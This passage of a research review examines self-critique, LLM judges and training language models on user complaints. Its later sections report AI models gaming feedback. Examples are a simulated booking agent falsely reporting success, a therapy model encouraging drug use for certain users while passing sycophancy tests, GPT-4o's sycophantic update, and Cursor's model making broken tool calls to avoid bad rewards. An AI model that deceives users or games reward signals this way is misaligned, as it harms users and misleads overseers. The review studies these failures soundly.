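The 34% figure is even less certain, because the researchers used these verdicts to select the cases. Suppose the verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash really fixes 75 of 100 problems without feedback. The LLM judge would count 67.5 of those 75 as fixed, along with 2.5 of the other 25, which gives the reported 70%. Of the 30 answers it counted as failures, 7.5 would really be successes. In about a quarter of the selected cases, both revisions would then have fixed the problem, and neither choice would be a clear mistake.

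Even if the judge had chosen the revision without feedback in all of those cases, it would still have chosen the faulty answer in about half of the rest. So the problem would remain at this error rate, but the low kappa suggests the real rate may be higher. The planted errors are better evidence that LLM judges undervalue corrections, and they show a smaller bias.

### Better for this user or for everyone

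The two papers differ in more than their conclusions.

| | Liu and colleagues | Don-Yehiya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without feedback | Regenerated from the request | Revised from the old answer |
| Complaints about personal taste | Included | Mostly filtered out |
| Main measure | Which answer a reward model prefers | Whether the answer addresses the complaint |

Liu and colleagues added both the complaint and the old answer to the model's input, so their results can't show whether the complaint was unhelpful or the old answer was harmful. Many of the old answers came from weak models such as Vicuna-13B, and a revision may keep their structure and mistakes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues isolated the effect of the complaint, but did not test whether revising an answer works better than writing a new one. Feedback could improve revisions even if a strong model does even better without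 seeing a weak model's answer.

One measure is whether the new answer fixes this user's problem, and the other is whether it is better for people in general who make the same request. The vegan recipe succeeds on the first and may fail on the second. When the reward model was given only the request, nothing in its input favored a change that one user wanted.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on revised answers and, for comparison, on regenerated ones. To evaluate the trained models, they had OpenAI's o3 read a user's earlier conversations and judge how that user would rate the models' answers. They also used two general benchmarks.

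| Evaluation | Trained on regenerated answers | Trained on revised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judged for a particular user | 46.3% | 52.0% |
| Arena-Hard | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 34.7% | 35.2% |

Using the complaints raised scores by 5.7 points when o3 judged answers for a particular user, but by about a point or less on the general benchmarks. This fits the idea that complaints mostly show what particular users want, although o3 was guessing at those users' opinions. Ten people also judged some of the answers, but they compared the model trained on revisions with the untrained model, so their judgments don't show whether revising an answer works better than regenerating it. The researchers had discarded revisions that scored below the original answer, which may have removed many unhelpful complaints.

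A model judge can reach a different verdict when it is given the user's preferences. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers that followed users' stated preferences and compare them with answers that did not. GPT-4 often chose the other answers until the researchers gave it the preferences as a checklist. With the checklist, it chose more than 70% of the answers written to match the preferences. This result partly shares the problem with the fix rates, because the checklist contained the same preferences used to write those answers. Even with checklists, GPT-4's verdicts matched those of human experts only 57% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 63% of the time.

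### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A better experiment would separate the effect of the complaint from that of the old answer, and ask different people about different kinds of improvement. For each real complaint, the same model would write four new answers.

| | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Without the old answer | Regeneration | New answer from the request and complaint |
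| With the old answer | Unaided revision | Revision with feedback |

The user who complained would then say which answers fixed the problem and which they preferred, without being told how the model had produced them. Other people who might make the same request would compare the answers without seeing the complaint. Experts or automatic tests would check whether the answers were correct, since a user may prefer an answer that follows their mistaken correction. LLM judges would compare the same answers with and without the complaint, to show whether their verdicts match those of the user, the other people, or the experts and tests.

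If experts found the answers written with feedback more accurate but LLM judges preferred those written without it, that would support Don-Yehiya and colleagues. If only the users who complained preferred the answers written with feedback, the complaints would be useful in those conversations but poor data for training a model for everyone. If the complaint helped only when the model didn't see the old answer, the old answer would probably explain much of Liu and colleagues' result.

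The original users are important because their messages express only part of what they think. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people privately recorded their reactions as they used a chatbot. An LLM judge rated how well each person's next message covered their reaction to the previous answer, and the average was 2.00 on a scale from 1 to 5. When three leading models guessed the reactions from the conversation, including the next message if there was one, their guesses averaged 2.54. The same method could collect users' verdicts on new answers while they still remember what they wanted, though writing down a reaction may change it.

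By a standard calculation, the experiment would need about 780 human comparisons to detect reliably that people prefer one version 55% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried a small human comparison of whole answers and found it very difficult, because the answers were long and covered many specialist subjects. Coding requests would be the easiest place to start. In the database example, the researchers could run all four answers on copies of the data and see which accounts remained. People would then need to judge only the parts that a test can't check.

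## Having the model criticise its own answer

A system can have the model look for faults in every answer and correct them before the user reads it, without waiting for a complaint. This saves the user effort and also checks answers that nobody would have complained about. But when the model criticises its own answer, it has no more information than it had when it wrote the answer.

### The self-critique loop

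Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, described the best-known early version of the method, which uses one model throughout:

1. The model answers the request.
2. The model reads the request and its answer, and writes a criticism. Examples in the prompt encourage it to pick out the words that need changing and suggest a specific change.
3. If the criticism rates the answer as good enough, or the loop has reached its limit (four rounds in the experiments), the system returns the latest answer.
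4. Otherwise the model writes a new answer from the request and all the earlier answers and criticisms, and the loop goes back to step 2.

In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one by one. It then criticised the program as slow and suggested a formula, and the next version used N(N + 1)/2.

The gains from self-criticism depended on the task. GPT-4's revised replies in conversation won 74.6% of comparisons with its first replies, but its accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematics solutions was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. The gain in mathematics exceeded 5 points when an outside source identified wrong answers. That source provided the same information as a user whose complaints are always correct but don't explain the error.

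Huang and colleagues faulted RCI and Reflexion, among other methods, for using the right answer to decide when to stop revising. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without it, one round of self-critique cut accuracy to 38.1%. Many of the wrong options looked relevant, and asking the model to review its answer may have pushed it towards one of them.

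Huang and colleagues also objected that in one Self-Refine task, writing a sentence using a long list of words, the criticism prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt did. Madaan and colleagues had reported that self-critique raised the score on this task from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8% and self-critique lowered the score to 75.1%. The models in both papers are obsolete, but later studies still need to withhold the right answer from the model and make the first prompt as clear as the criticism prompt.

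### The argument for an outside signal

The case for relying on user complaints has two premises. First, a model's criticism tends to miss the errors in its own answers, because the same knowledge produced both. Second, users know things the model doesn't, such as what they wanted and what happened when they ran a suggested command. If both are true, complaints should catch errors that self-critique misses.

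How many wrong answers self-critique and user complaints catch together depends on how much they overlap. If self-critique catches 60 of 100 wrong answers and users complain about 40 of the 100, the two together catch all 100 if there is no overlap, but only 60 if self-critique also catches every answer users complain about.

| Errors that users notice | Caught by at least one | Added by users |
|---|---|---|
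| Only errors that self-critique also catches | 60 | 0 |
| 40% of all errors, whether or not self-critique catches them | 76 | 16 |
| Only errors that self-critique misses | 100 | 40 |

User complaints can be useful even if the user's knowledge isn't completely independent of the model's. But they add little if users notice only obvious errors that the model can find itself.

### Errors that a model corrects only for someone else

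Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models overlook an error because it is their own. Each test placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's unfinished reply. For example, when the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 was placed in its reply, a model ended the reply there, but it corrected the same statement when the user made it. The other tests ranged up to multi-step mathematical solutions.

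The blind spot is

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's, but 20% of the time when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models without extended reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

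Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could correct most of these errors but usually didn't try. A user complaint that gives no details may work partly the same way, by prompting the model to check. But every reply in the test contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct, and presented them as if the user had made them. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge to spot them, which neither "Wait" nor a change of speaker can supply. This result is better evidence for the first premise than the 64.5% figure, because a model's real mistakes are more likely than planted ones to match its false beliefs.

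Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, asked models to check reasoning that contained a wrong claim. In some conditions they also repeated the claim in a message labelled as coming from the user, a tool or stored memory. Llama 3.3 70B never pointed out the error when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning. It pointed out the error 60% of the time when the claim also appeared as a user's message, and 86.7% of the time when it also appeared as a memory.

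Each figure comes from only 30 problems. The extra message contained only the wrong claim, so it also showed the model where the error was. The models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error, and the relabelling made them report more errors without improving their final answers.

### When checking is easier than answering

The first premise is weaker when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. A standard example is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, where the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every condition in a long list holds. Finding such a choice can take an enormous search, but checking a proposed one takes a single pass through the list.

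Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models revise their own answers without outside help. The table compares correction and cave rates, calculated from the published counts, on SAT and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

| Model | SAT: correction rate | SAT: cave rate | Expert questions: correction rate | Expert questions: cave rate |
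|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 for SAT, 2.5 for expert questions) | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

On SAT, the models corrected at least half of their wrong answers and lost almost none of their right ones. On the expert questions, four of the five models lost more than half of their right answers. Haiku's review of its answers to these questions did little to separate right ones from wrong ones. Its final accuracy was 13.5%. If it had ignored its first answers and written new ones with that accuracy, it would have corrected 13.5% of its errors and lost 86.5% of its right answers, which is close to what happened.

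Accuracy on the expert questions still rose slightly for all five models, because they had few right answers to lose. On another set of multiple-choice puzzles, Haiku's accuracy fell half a percentage point from 35%. Across that benchmark's puzzle types, self-critique tended to help more where LLM judges rated answers easier to check (a correlation of 0.65). Stav and colleagues did not compare self-critique with a plain second attempt, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

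In the database example, the model can easily check whether a delete command has a condition. Checking whether that condition matches what the user means by "inactive" is much harder, and the model can't do it by rereading the command.

The wording of the request for a review also matters. Zhang tried five wordings with 11 models on yes/no reading questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. Stronger instructions to switch answers changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. By contrast, when OLMo-3-7B could keep or change its answers to school mathematics problems, the review neither corrected nor introduced any errors.

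Some reported gains from self-correction don't come from finding errors. In *The Calibration Floor* (2026), the model Hy3 gained 27.5 points on MMLU after self-correction. But whenever the grading program could read both the first and second answers, they were the same. The gain came entirely from cases where the program couldn't read the first answer, probably because the model often ran out of space before stating it.

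A similar problem may affect Zhang's largest gain on school mathematics, where Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. The starting score is suspiciously low, since the older and larger Llama 2 70B scored 62% on a sample of the same problems in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

### Knowing what the answer needs

Many requests have requirements that the model can't check because it doesn't know them. RefineBench measures the effect of supplying them. Lee and colleagues gave models up to five attempts at each problem under different conditions. In self-refinement, the model received no feedback and decided when to stop. In guided refinement, the condition described earlier, the feedback listed the checklist items the model had missed. For two models, they also tried an intermediate condition that showed the whole checklist but not which items the answer had failed.

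| Share of answers that met every item | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| Fifth attempt, self-refinement | 31.3% | 4.6% |
| Fifth attempt, with the whole checklist | 75.8% | 48.2% |
| Fifth attempt, with the missed items | 94.7% | 69.7% |

Seeing the checklist produced most of the improvement, and learning which items were missing added about 20 points more. The models could find many of their own faults once they had the checklist. GPT-5 gained only 1.6 points overall from self-refinement, and none of the 34 models gained more than 2.6. Results varied by subject, though, and Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law questions.

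These results support the second premise, because a user often knows part of the standard. But when Lee and colleagues gave models half of the checklist, the models met those items reliably and still struggled with the rest. So a user who asks for a shorter email will probably get one, but the model may not notice that the email also has the wrong date.

### Errors that users also miss

Users also miss errors, including some that the model misses. An invented claim with a convincing source may look right to both. As described earlier, users gave no open sign of a problem in half of the failed conversations where they had written more than once. A test or a second reading would often also catch the errors that users notice most easily, such as a crash.

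The experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues on real complaints gives a rough idea of how much self-critique and user feedback overlap. Gemini 3 Flash fixed most of the problems without seeing the complaint, but seeing it helped with about one in five. The experiment covered only errors that a user had reported, so it doesn't measure how many unreported errors self-critique would catch. A system can benefit from both by having the model check each answer for errors first and letting the user report any that remain.

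### Training models to correct themselves

In 2024, self-critique still made some capable models less accurate. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found that Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of mathematics problems on its first attempt and 41.4% after they asked it to correct any errors. They first trained the model to imitate examples of successful corrections. One trained version still lost 14.2 percentage points on the second attempt, and the best gained 1.8.

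Imitation failed for two reasons. The model learned to correct the mistakes in the examples, but after training it made different ones. It also learned to give the best first answer it could and then change little or nothing.

Their method, SCoRe, instead trains the model on its own attempts and rewards it for right answers. The first stage trains the model to improve its second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would write, so the model can't succeed just by improving its first answer. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement between them. On the mathematics problems, SCoRe raised the change in score from the first attempt to the second by 15.6 points, which implies that the second attempt gained about 4 points instead of losing 11.

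Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, found a similar benefit for agents that work by typing commands into a computer. After the student agent finished a solution, a stronger model took over and showed how to check and repair it. Training on these demonstrations raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 46.4% to 63.3%. Training on the stronger model's complete runs raised it to only 55.1%, probably because those runs contained fewer of the student's typical mistakes.

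Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, learn to correct themselves as they work. Their training data often contains words such as "wait" and "hold on", which are rare in the data for ordinary chat models. In Tsui's tests, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of planted errors with reasoning turned off and 84.3% with it turned on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the rate to 86.8%, about the same as turning reasoning on.

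*ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that reasoning models check individual steps about 19 times per problem and the whole solution about 6 times. Checks of individual steps often correct errors, but most checks of the whole solution just restate the answer. A separate round of self-critique may therefore add little when a model has already checked its work. In RefineBench, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 70% less reasoning after its first attempt, and its score did not improve.

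*Beyond Output Critique* (Rahmani, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applied Self-Refine to two reasoning models from early 2025. Average accuracy on five sets of puzzles and mathematics problems fell from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1. The paper's alternative has the model restate the task, with its variables and constraints, before it tries again. This raised the averages to 78% and 72%. The gains are small, and two of the five sets contain only 30 problems each, but the results suggest that having a model restate the task can help more than having it criticise its answer.

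### Predicting the user's reply

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained a model to predict how the user would respond to its answer and to revise the answer before showing it. In each round, the model asks the user a question, writes a draft or submits the last draft it showed. When it writes a draft, it also writes the reply it expects from the user. A fixed set of rules classifies that reply as satisfied or dissatisfied. If the reply is classified as dissatisfied, the model revises the draft and predicts again, up to three times, and the user sees only the last version.

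During training, another language model plays the user. It replies to the draft the assistant shows and, after the conversation, to the hidden drafts. The assistant learns to predict these replies. Reinforcement learning also rewards the assistant for completing the task, with a small penalty for conversation length.

The assistant was Qwen3-8B and the simulated user was the larger Qwen3-32B. The table shows the share of mathematics problems solved, the share of programming tests passed, and how closely a document's wording matched a reference version.

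| Version of the assistant | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| Trained with ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| Drafts and revises, without training on the user's replies | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| Full method | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

Comparing the last two rows best isolates the value of learning to predict replies. Each difference between them is small enough to be chance, but learning to predict replies also raised all three scores when the researchers removed the penalty for long conversations. With the penalty, it reduced the number of replies the user had to write by 8% in coding and 17% in writing.

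The method is still self-critique when in use, because the predicted reply contains nothing the model didn't already know. In the database example, the model might predict "That would delete accounts I need" and add the missing condition. It can't predict that this company records inactive accounts in a different column, so it would have to ask. After training, the model asked questions in about a third of its rounds in writing tasks, where the request left the most unspecified, and almost never in mathematics or coding. When Zeng and colleagues encouraged it to ask more, its scores fell.

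Real users will be harder to predict than a user simulated by a model from the same family. In the ThoughtTrace study described earlier, even leading models had trouble guessing people's private reactions to chatbot answers. A wrong prediction could lead the model to worsen a draft the user would have liked.

### Tests, tools and separate critics

Other sources of feedback can supply some of what self-critique lacks without involving the user.

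| Source | What it can add | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Whether the answer works in a particular case | Cases that nobody thought to test |
| Search tool or database | Facts the model doesn't know | Facts that are outdated or missing from the source |
| Separate critic model | Different knowledge and habits | Errors that both models make |

When a model misunderstands a task, the tests it writes may repeat the misunderstanding, which a developer's tests can expose. Luo and colleagues measured how well ten agents checked their own work on a set of command-line tasks. They replayed each run to the point where the agent first had a complete solution, then checked that solution with the official tests.

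The agents checked 99.5% of their solutions but detected only 61.4% of the wrong ones, and repaired 49.4% of the errors they detected. Solutions were wrong 92.7% of the time when a check found a fault, but right only 51.5% of the time when it found none, so passing the agent's own check was weak evidence that a solution was right. The repair rate ranged from 23.7% to 75.7% between agents, so the averages are a poor guide to how the best models perform.

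In one of their examples, an agent wrote a script that had to read a database address. The agent found a bug by testing an address that included a port number. It probably wouldn't have tested one if it hadn't known that addresses can include a port number.

Separate critics have a similar weakness if they are copies of the same model. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's solutions to school mathematics problems. This method reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses in total, while taking the most common answer from nine independent attempts reached 88.2%. A critic from another company may still share many of the model's errors, as the experiments with LLM judges showed. In Yen and colleagues' experiments, a critic helped on specialist tasks only when it had the grading criteria.

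Outside checks can also come before the answer is finished. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four open models were poor at noticing errors during their own reasoning, but inserting a signal of low confidence steered them away from wrong lines of reasoning. Even when the researchers had located the error, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) proposes training models to state intermediate claims in a form that a program can check using little compute, and to repair their reasoning when a check fails. Such a program could catch a wrong sum or a delete command without a condition, but the user would still have to say which accounts to keep.

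## Training models on user complaints

Developers can train a model on complaints to respond well when a user objects, or to avoid making the error in the first place. In the database example, a model trained for the first purpose would find the missing condition after the user writes "That's wrong", while a model trained for the second would include the condition in its first answer to the next user.

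### Learning from "try again"

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that were rewarded in training. The model usually gets one attempt at each problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* that this single-attempt training makes models poor at revising. After such training, when their model failed a problem five times, it gave the same wrong answer each time in about 70% of cases.

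This happens because the training concentrates probability on a few answers. If a model gives answer y with probability q(y), two independent attempts match with probability equal to the sum of q(y)² over all answers. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time will therefore match itself at least 81% of the time. To do better, it has to take into account that its earlier attempt failed.

Their method, Unary Feedback as Observation (UFO), adds that information to ordinary mathematics problems. The model answers, and a program compares the answer with the correct one. If the answer is wrong, the program adds "Try Again" to the conversation and the model answers again with its earlier attempts in view. The episode ends when the model is right or runs out of attempts, usually after five. The reward is

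R = γᵗ − λ(1 − E/T)

where t is the attempt that succeeded, T is the number of attempts, E is the number of different answers among them, and λ sets the penalty for repetition. The first term is zero if no attempt succeeds. With γ at 0.5, a right answer earns 0.5 on the first attempt and 0.125 on the third. If the two wrong answers before it were identical, the model loses λ/3.

The table compares UFO with the same training algorithm limited to one attempt per problem. It shows the share of problems solved within five attempts, after training on mathematics only.

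| Model and test | Before training | Single-attempt training | UFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 52.3% | 79.7% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.4% | 85.1% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 50.8% | 86.7% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 75.2% | 66.8% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 62.5% | 50.8% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HotpotQA (factual questions) | 29.7% | 44.5% | 39.8% |

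UFO added 5 to 9 points in mathematics, and most other subjects also improved. Part of the MMLU gain may come from not repeating rejected options. But UFO models also did better on their first attempt, so avoiding repeats was not the only benefit. Using "try again" instead of a blank prompt raised peak performance by more than 8%.

The message in this training came from an answer checker, so it was always accurate. Real users also object to right answers, but the model never saw a false complaint in training. The penalty for repetition encouraged it to change its answer every time. Because each episode ended with the first right answer, the success rates can't show whether the training made the model more likely to abandon a right answer when a user objects. A developer could add episodes in which a simulated user objects to a right answer, and reward the model for keeping it.

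### Pairing a rejected answer with a new one

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, used real complaints to improve first answers. They took about 11,000 ChatGPT answers from the WildFeedback collection that had dissatisfied users, and paired each with a new answer from the model they were training. The old answer is the "rejected" one and the new answer is the "chosen" one. Training then minimises a standard measure called the DPO loss (for direct preference optimisation):

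−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. The model gives an answer with probability π, and a frozen copy of the model gives it with probability π₀. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. The researchers then sampled new answers from the improved model and repeated the process.

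Nobody checks that the new answer is better than the old one. The model had the complaint when it wrote the new answer, but a version given only the original request did nearly as well, so the complaint's content contributed little.

Before this training, the researchers warm-started the models on 491 conversations in which a revision had satisfied a dissatisfied user. For each of two sizes of Qwen2.5, the table shows results for the version with the best WildBench score in the main experiment.

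| Measure and model | Before | After warm start | After DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench, 7B | 48.7 | 49.1 | 51.7 |
| WildBench, 14B | 55.1 | 54.9 | 58.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, 7B | 37.7% | 42.7% | 46.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, 14B | 36.7% | 40.3% | 48.8% |
| Win rate adjusted for length, 7B | 39.7% | 42.1% | 42.7% |
| Win rate adjusted for length, 14B | 43.6% | 45.8% | 45.4% |

WildBench scores rose by about 3 points, a 6% increase. The gains on AlpacaEval 2.0 were much larger, but most of them disappeared after adjusting for length, which suggests that the models had learned to write longer answers. On the length-adjusted score, DRIFT did no better than the warm start for the 14B model and only slightly better for the 7B one. Using all 11,000 complaints instead of about 4,000 made little difference.

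The complaints may not be the main reason for the improvement. Older ChatGPT models wrote the rejected answers and Qwen2.5 wrote the chosen ones, so the training may partly have taught Qwen2.5 not to write like an older model. SPIN, a rival method, did the reverse. It treated old answers that had satisfied users as chosen and the model's own answers as rejected, and the 7B model's WildBench score fell to 42.9 and then 37.9. DRIFT also raised the 14B model's score to 59.3 when the training data used GPT-4's grades instead of user complaints. Training the model to reject old answers that drew no complaint would help show how much the complaints matter.

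### Using what the complaint says

Training can also use the content of a complaint. Jin and colleagues trained their model to prefer answers revised according to the complaint, and gave it a summary of each user's preferences during training. In principle, the model can then learn to give vegan recipes to a user who wants them without giving them to everyone.

For mathematics, the simulated users pointed out where an error was. Comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error" were generated for 10,000 wrong solutions in which people had already marked the faulty steps. As with UFO, every complaint was correct, but none explained the error or gave the right answer. After training on the revisions, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The published results for these benchmarks don't include a model trained on regenerated solutions,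 so they don't show how much the location helped.

### Which part of the answer to blame

DRIFT penalises a rejected answer as a whole, including the parts that were right. This is a form of the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which parts of a long output deserve credit or blame for the result. A model's probability of writing an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, so training that makes the answer less likely can lower any of them.

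In the database example, the rejected answer contains seven correct steps and one dangerous command. If the chosen answer starts with the same five steps word for word, training raises and lowers the probability of those words by the same amount, so the effects cancel out. But a new answer is usually worded differently from the first line onward. Training then also makes the original wording of the correct steps less likely, and the model may move away from a clear explanation because it appeared in the same answer as a faulty command.

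Some of this averages out over thousands of pairs. Revisions that change only step six and preference pairs built from marked passages both direct the training more precisely, but someone has to find step six first.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid the need for a second answer. They score each token of the original answer by how much the user's next message changes the model's probability of writing it. For token yᵢ, request x and next message o, the score is

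Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)]

Training makes tokens with a positive score more likely and tokens with a negative score less likely. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet" and replies "I said YES or NO only." The words after "YES" are less likely given this reply, so training mainly penalizes those words.

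The table applies the formula to the database example with invented probabilities.

| Part of the answer and complaint | Probability before | Probability with the complaint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct word in step one, any complaint | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Ending the command after "users", "That would delete accounts I need" | 80% | 10% | −2.08 |
| Ending the command after "users", "That's wrong" | 80% | 70% | −0.13 |

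The specific complaint puts nearly all of the penalty on the error. The bare complaint has little effect because the model still has to identify the error. This is especially hard here because, when the model scores a token, its input includes the complaint but only the part of the old answer before that token.

The researchers trained on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five reported measures, including AlpacaEval 2.0 (49.3% to 51.9%) and MMLU Pro (62.5% to 63.3%). Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on difficult mathematics and coding requests. Messages unrelated to the answer, such as a sudden arithmetic question after an email draft, produced scores near zero, so many changes of subject have little effect on training even without a separate detector. However, the method can't distinguish a sincere complaint from an attempt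 to steer the model towards harmful behaviour. A mistaken correction would also affect training if the model accepted it.

Scoring smaller parts of a conversation doesn't always improve training. *UserRL* (2025) trained agents in eight simulated settings and found that scoring a whole conversation worked better than scoring each turn separately. The experiment scored turns rather than words, but it suggests that a precise signal can be worse than a crude one if the blame often falls on the wrong part.

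### Fewer complaints without fewer errors

The main danger of training on complaints is that a model can reduce them by making its errors harder to notice. In the earlier notation, a is the share of right answers, and users complain about a share w of wrong answers and a share r of right ones. The share of all answers that draw a complaint is

(1 − a)w + ar

Training can lower this by raising a, as intended, or by lowering w. The table extends the earlier hypothetical case to one where training makes the model less accurate but more convincing.

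| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 100 | 20 | 25 |
| Share of wrong answers that draw a complaint | 40% | 20% |
| Share of right answers that draw a complaint | 5% | 5% |
| Complaints per 100 answers | 12 | 8.75 |

Complaints fall by more than a quarter while errors rise by a quarter, so a company that tracked only complaints would think the model had improved.

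The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

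The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. It believed that the new reward and other changes, including ones to memory, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. It did not publish a separate measurement of the ratings' effect, so how much they contributed is unknown.

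Automatic evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and gave more weight to the users' reaction. Because user approval had also helped to train the model, that reaction was not an independent check on the training.

### Learning to manipulate users

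In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced more extreme behaviour by repeatedly training Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about the trip so that the user would give up on it.

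In a therapy setting, some simulated users gave good ratings when the model encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the others appropriate advice. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed, because the tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour.

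The simulated users rewarded bad behaviour by design, so the results don't show how often this would happen with real users. The models are also old and small, although Gemma 2 models of up to 27B parameters behaved similarly. The booking result needs the fewest assumptions, because real users often can't see what an agent did and may rate a false report of success highly.

Newer work suggests that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy in general. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. After instruction tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with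 users' opinions rose more during the reinforcement learning that followed, from 81.8% to 93.5%.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) likewise reports that people's preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and that the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Neither result shows that live user ratings are harmless. The preference data in these studies came from fixed collections, so the models could not learn from users' reactions to their latest behaviour, whereas the models in the booking simulation could.

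### Training on live user behaviour

Some developers now update models from user behaviour within hours. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, described such a system for its Composer model in March 2026. According to Daily Dose of DS, the system's rewards include whether the user kept a suggested edit and whether they sent a dissatisfied follow-up. Cursor can release a new version of the model about every five hours. In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

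The training rewards those same signals, so the improvements don't establish that the code had fewer bugs. An edit that stays in the code is better evidence than the absence of a complaint, since developers often run their code, but an edit with a hidden bug can stay too. daily.dev, summarising Cursor's account, reports that Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work, by making broken tool calls and by asking unnecessary questions to put off edits.

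Cursor had earlier trained its code-completion model, Tab, on whether users accepted its suggestions. It reported that the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions, which is worthwhile but doesn't mean that Tab solved more of the user's problems.

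### Safeguards and their limits

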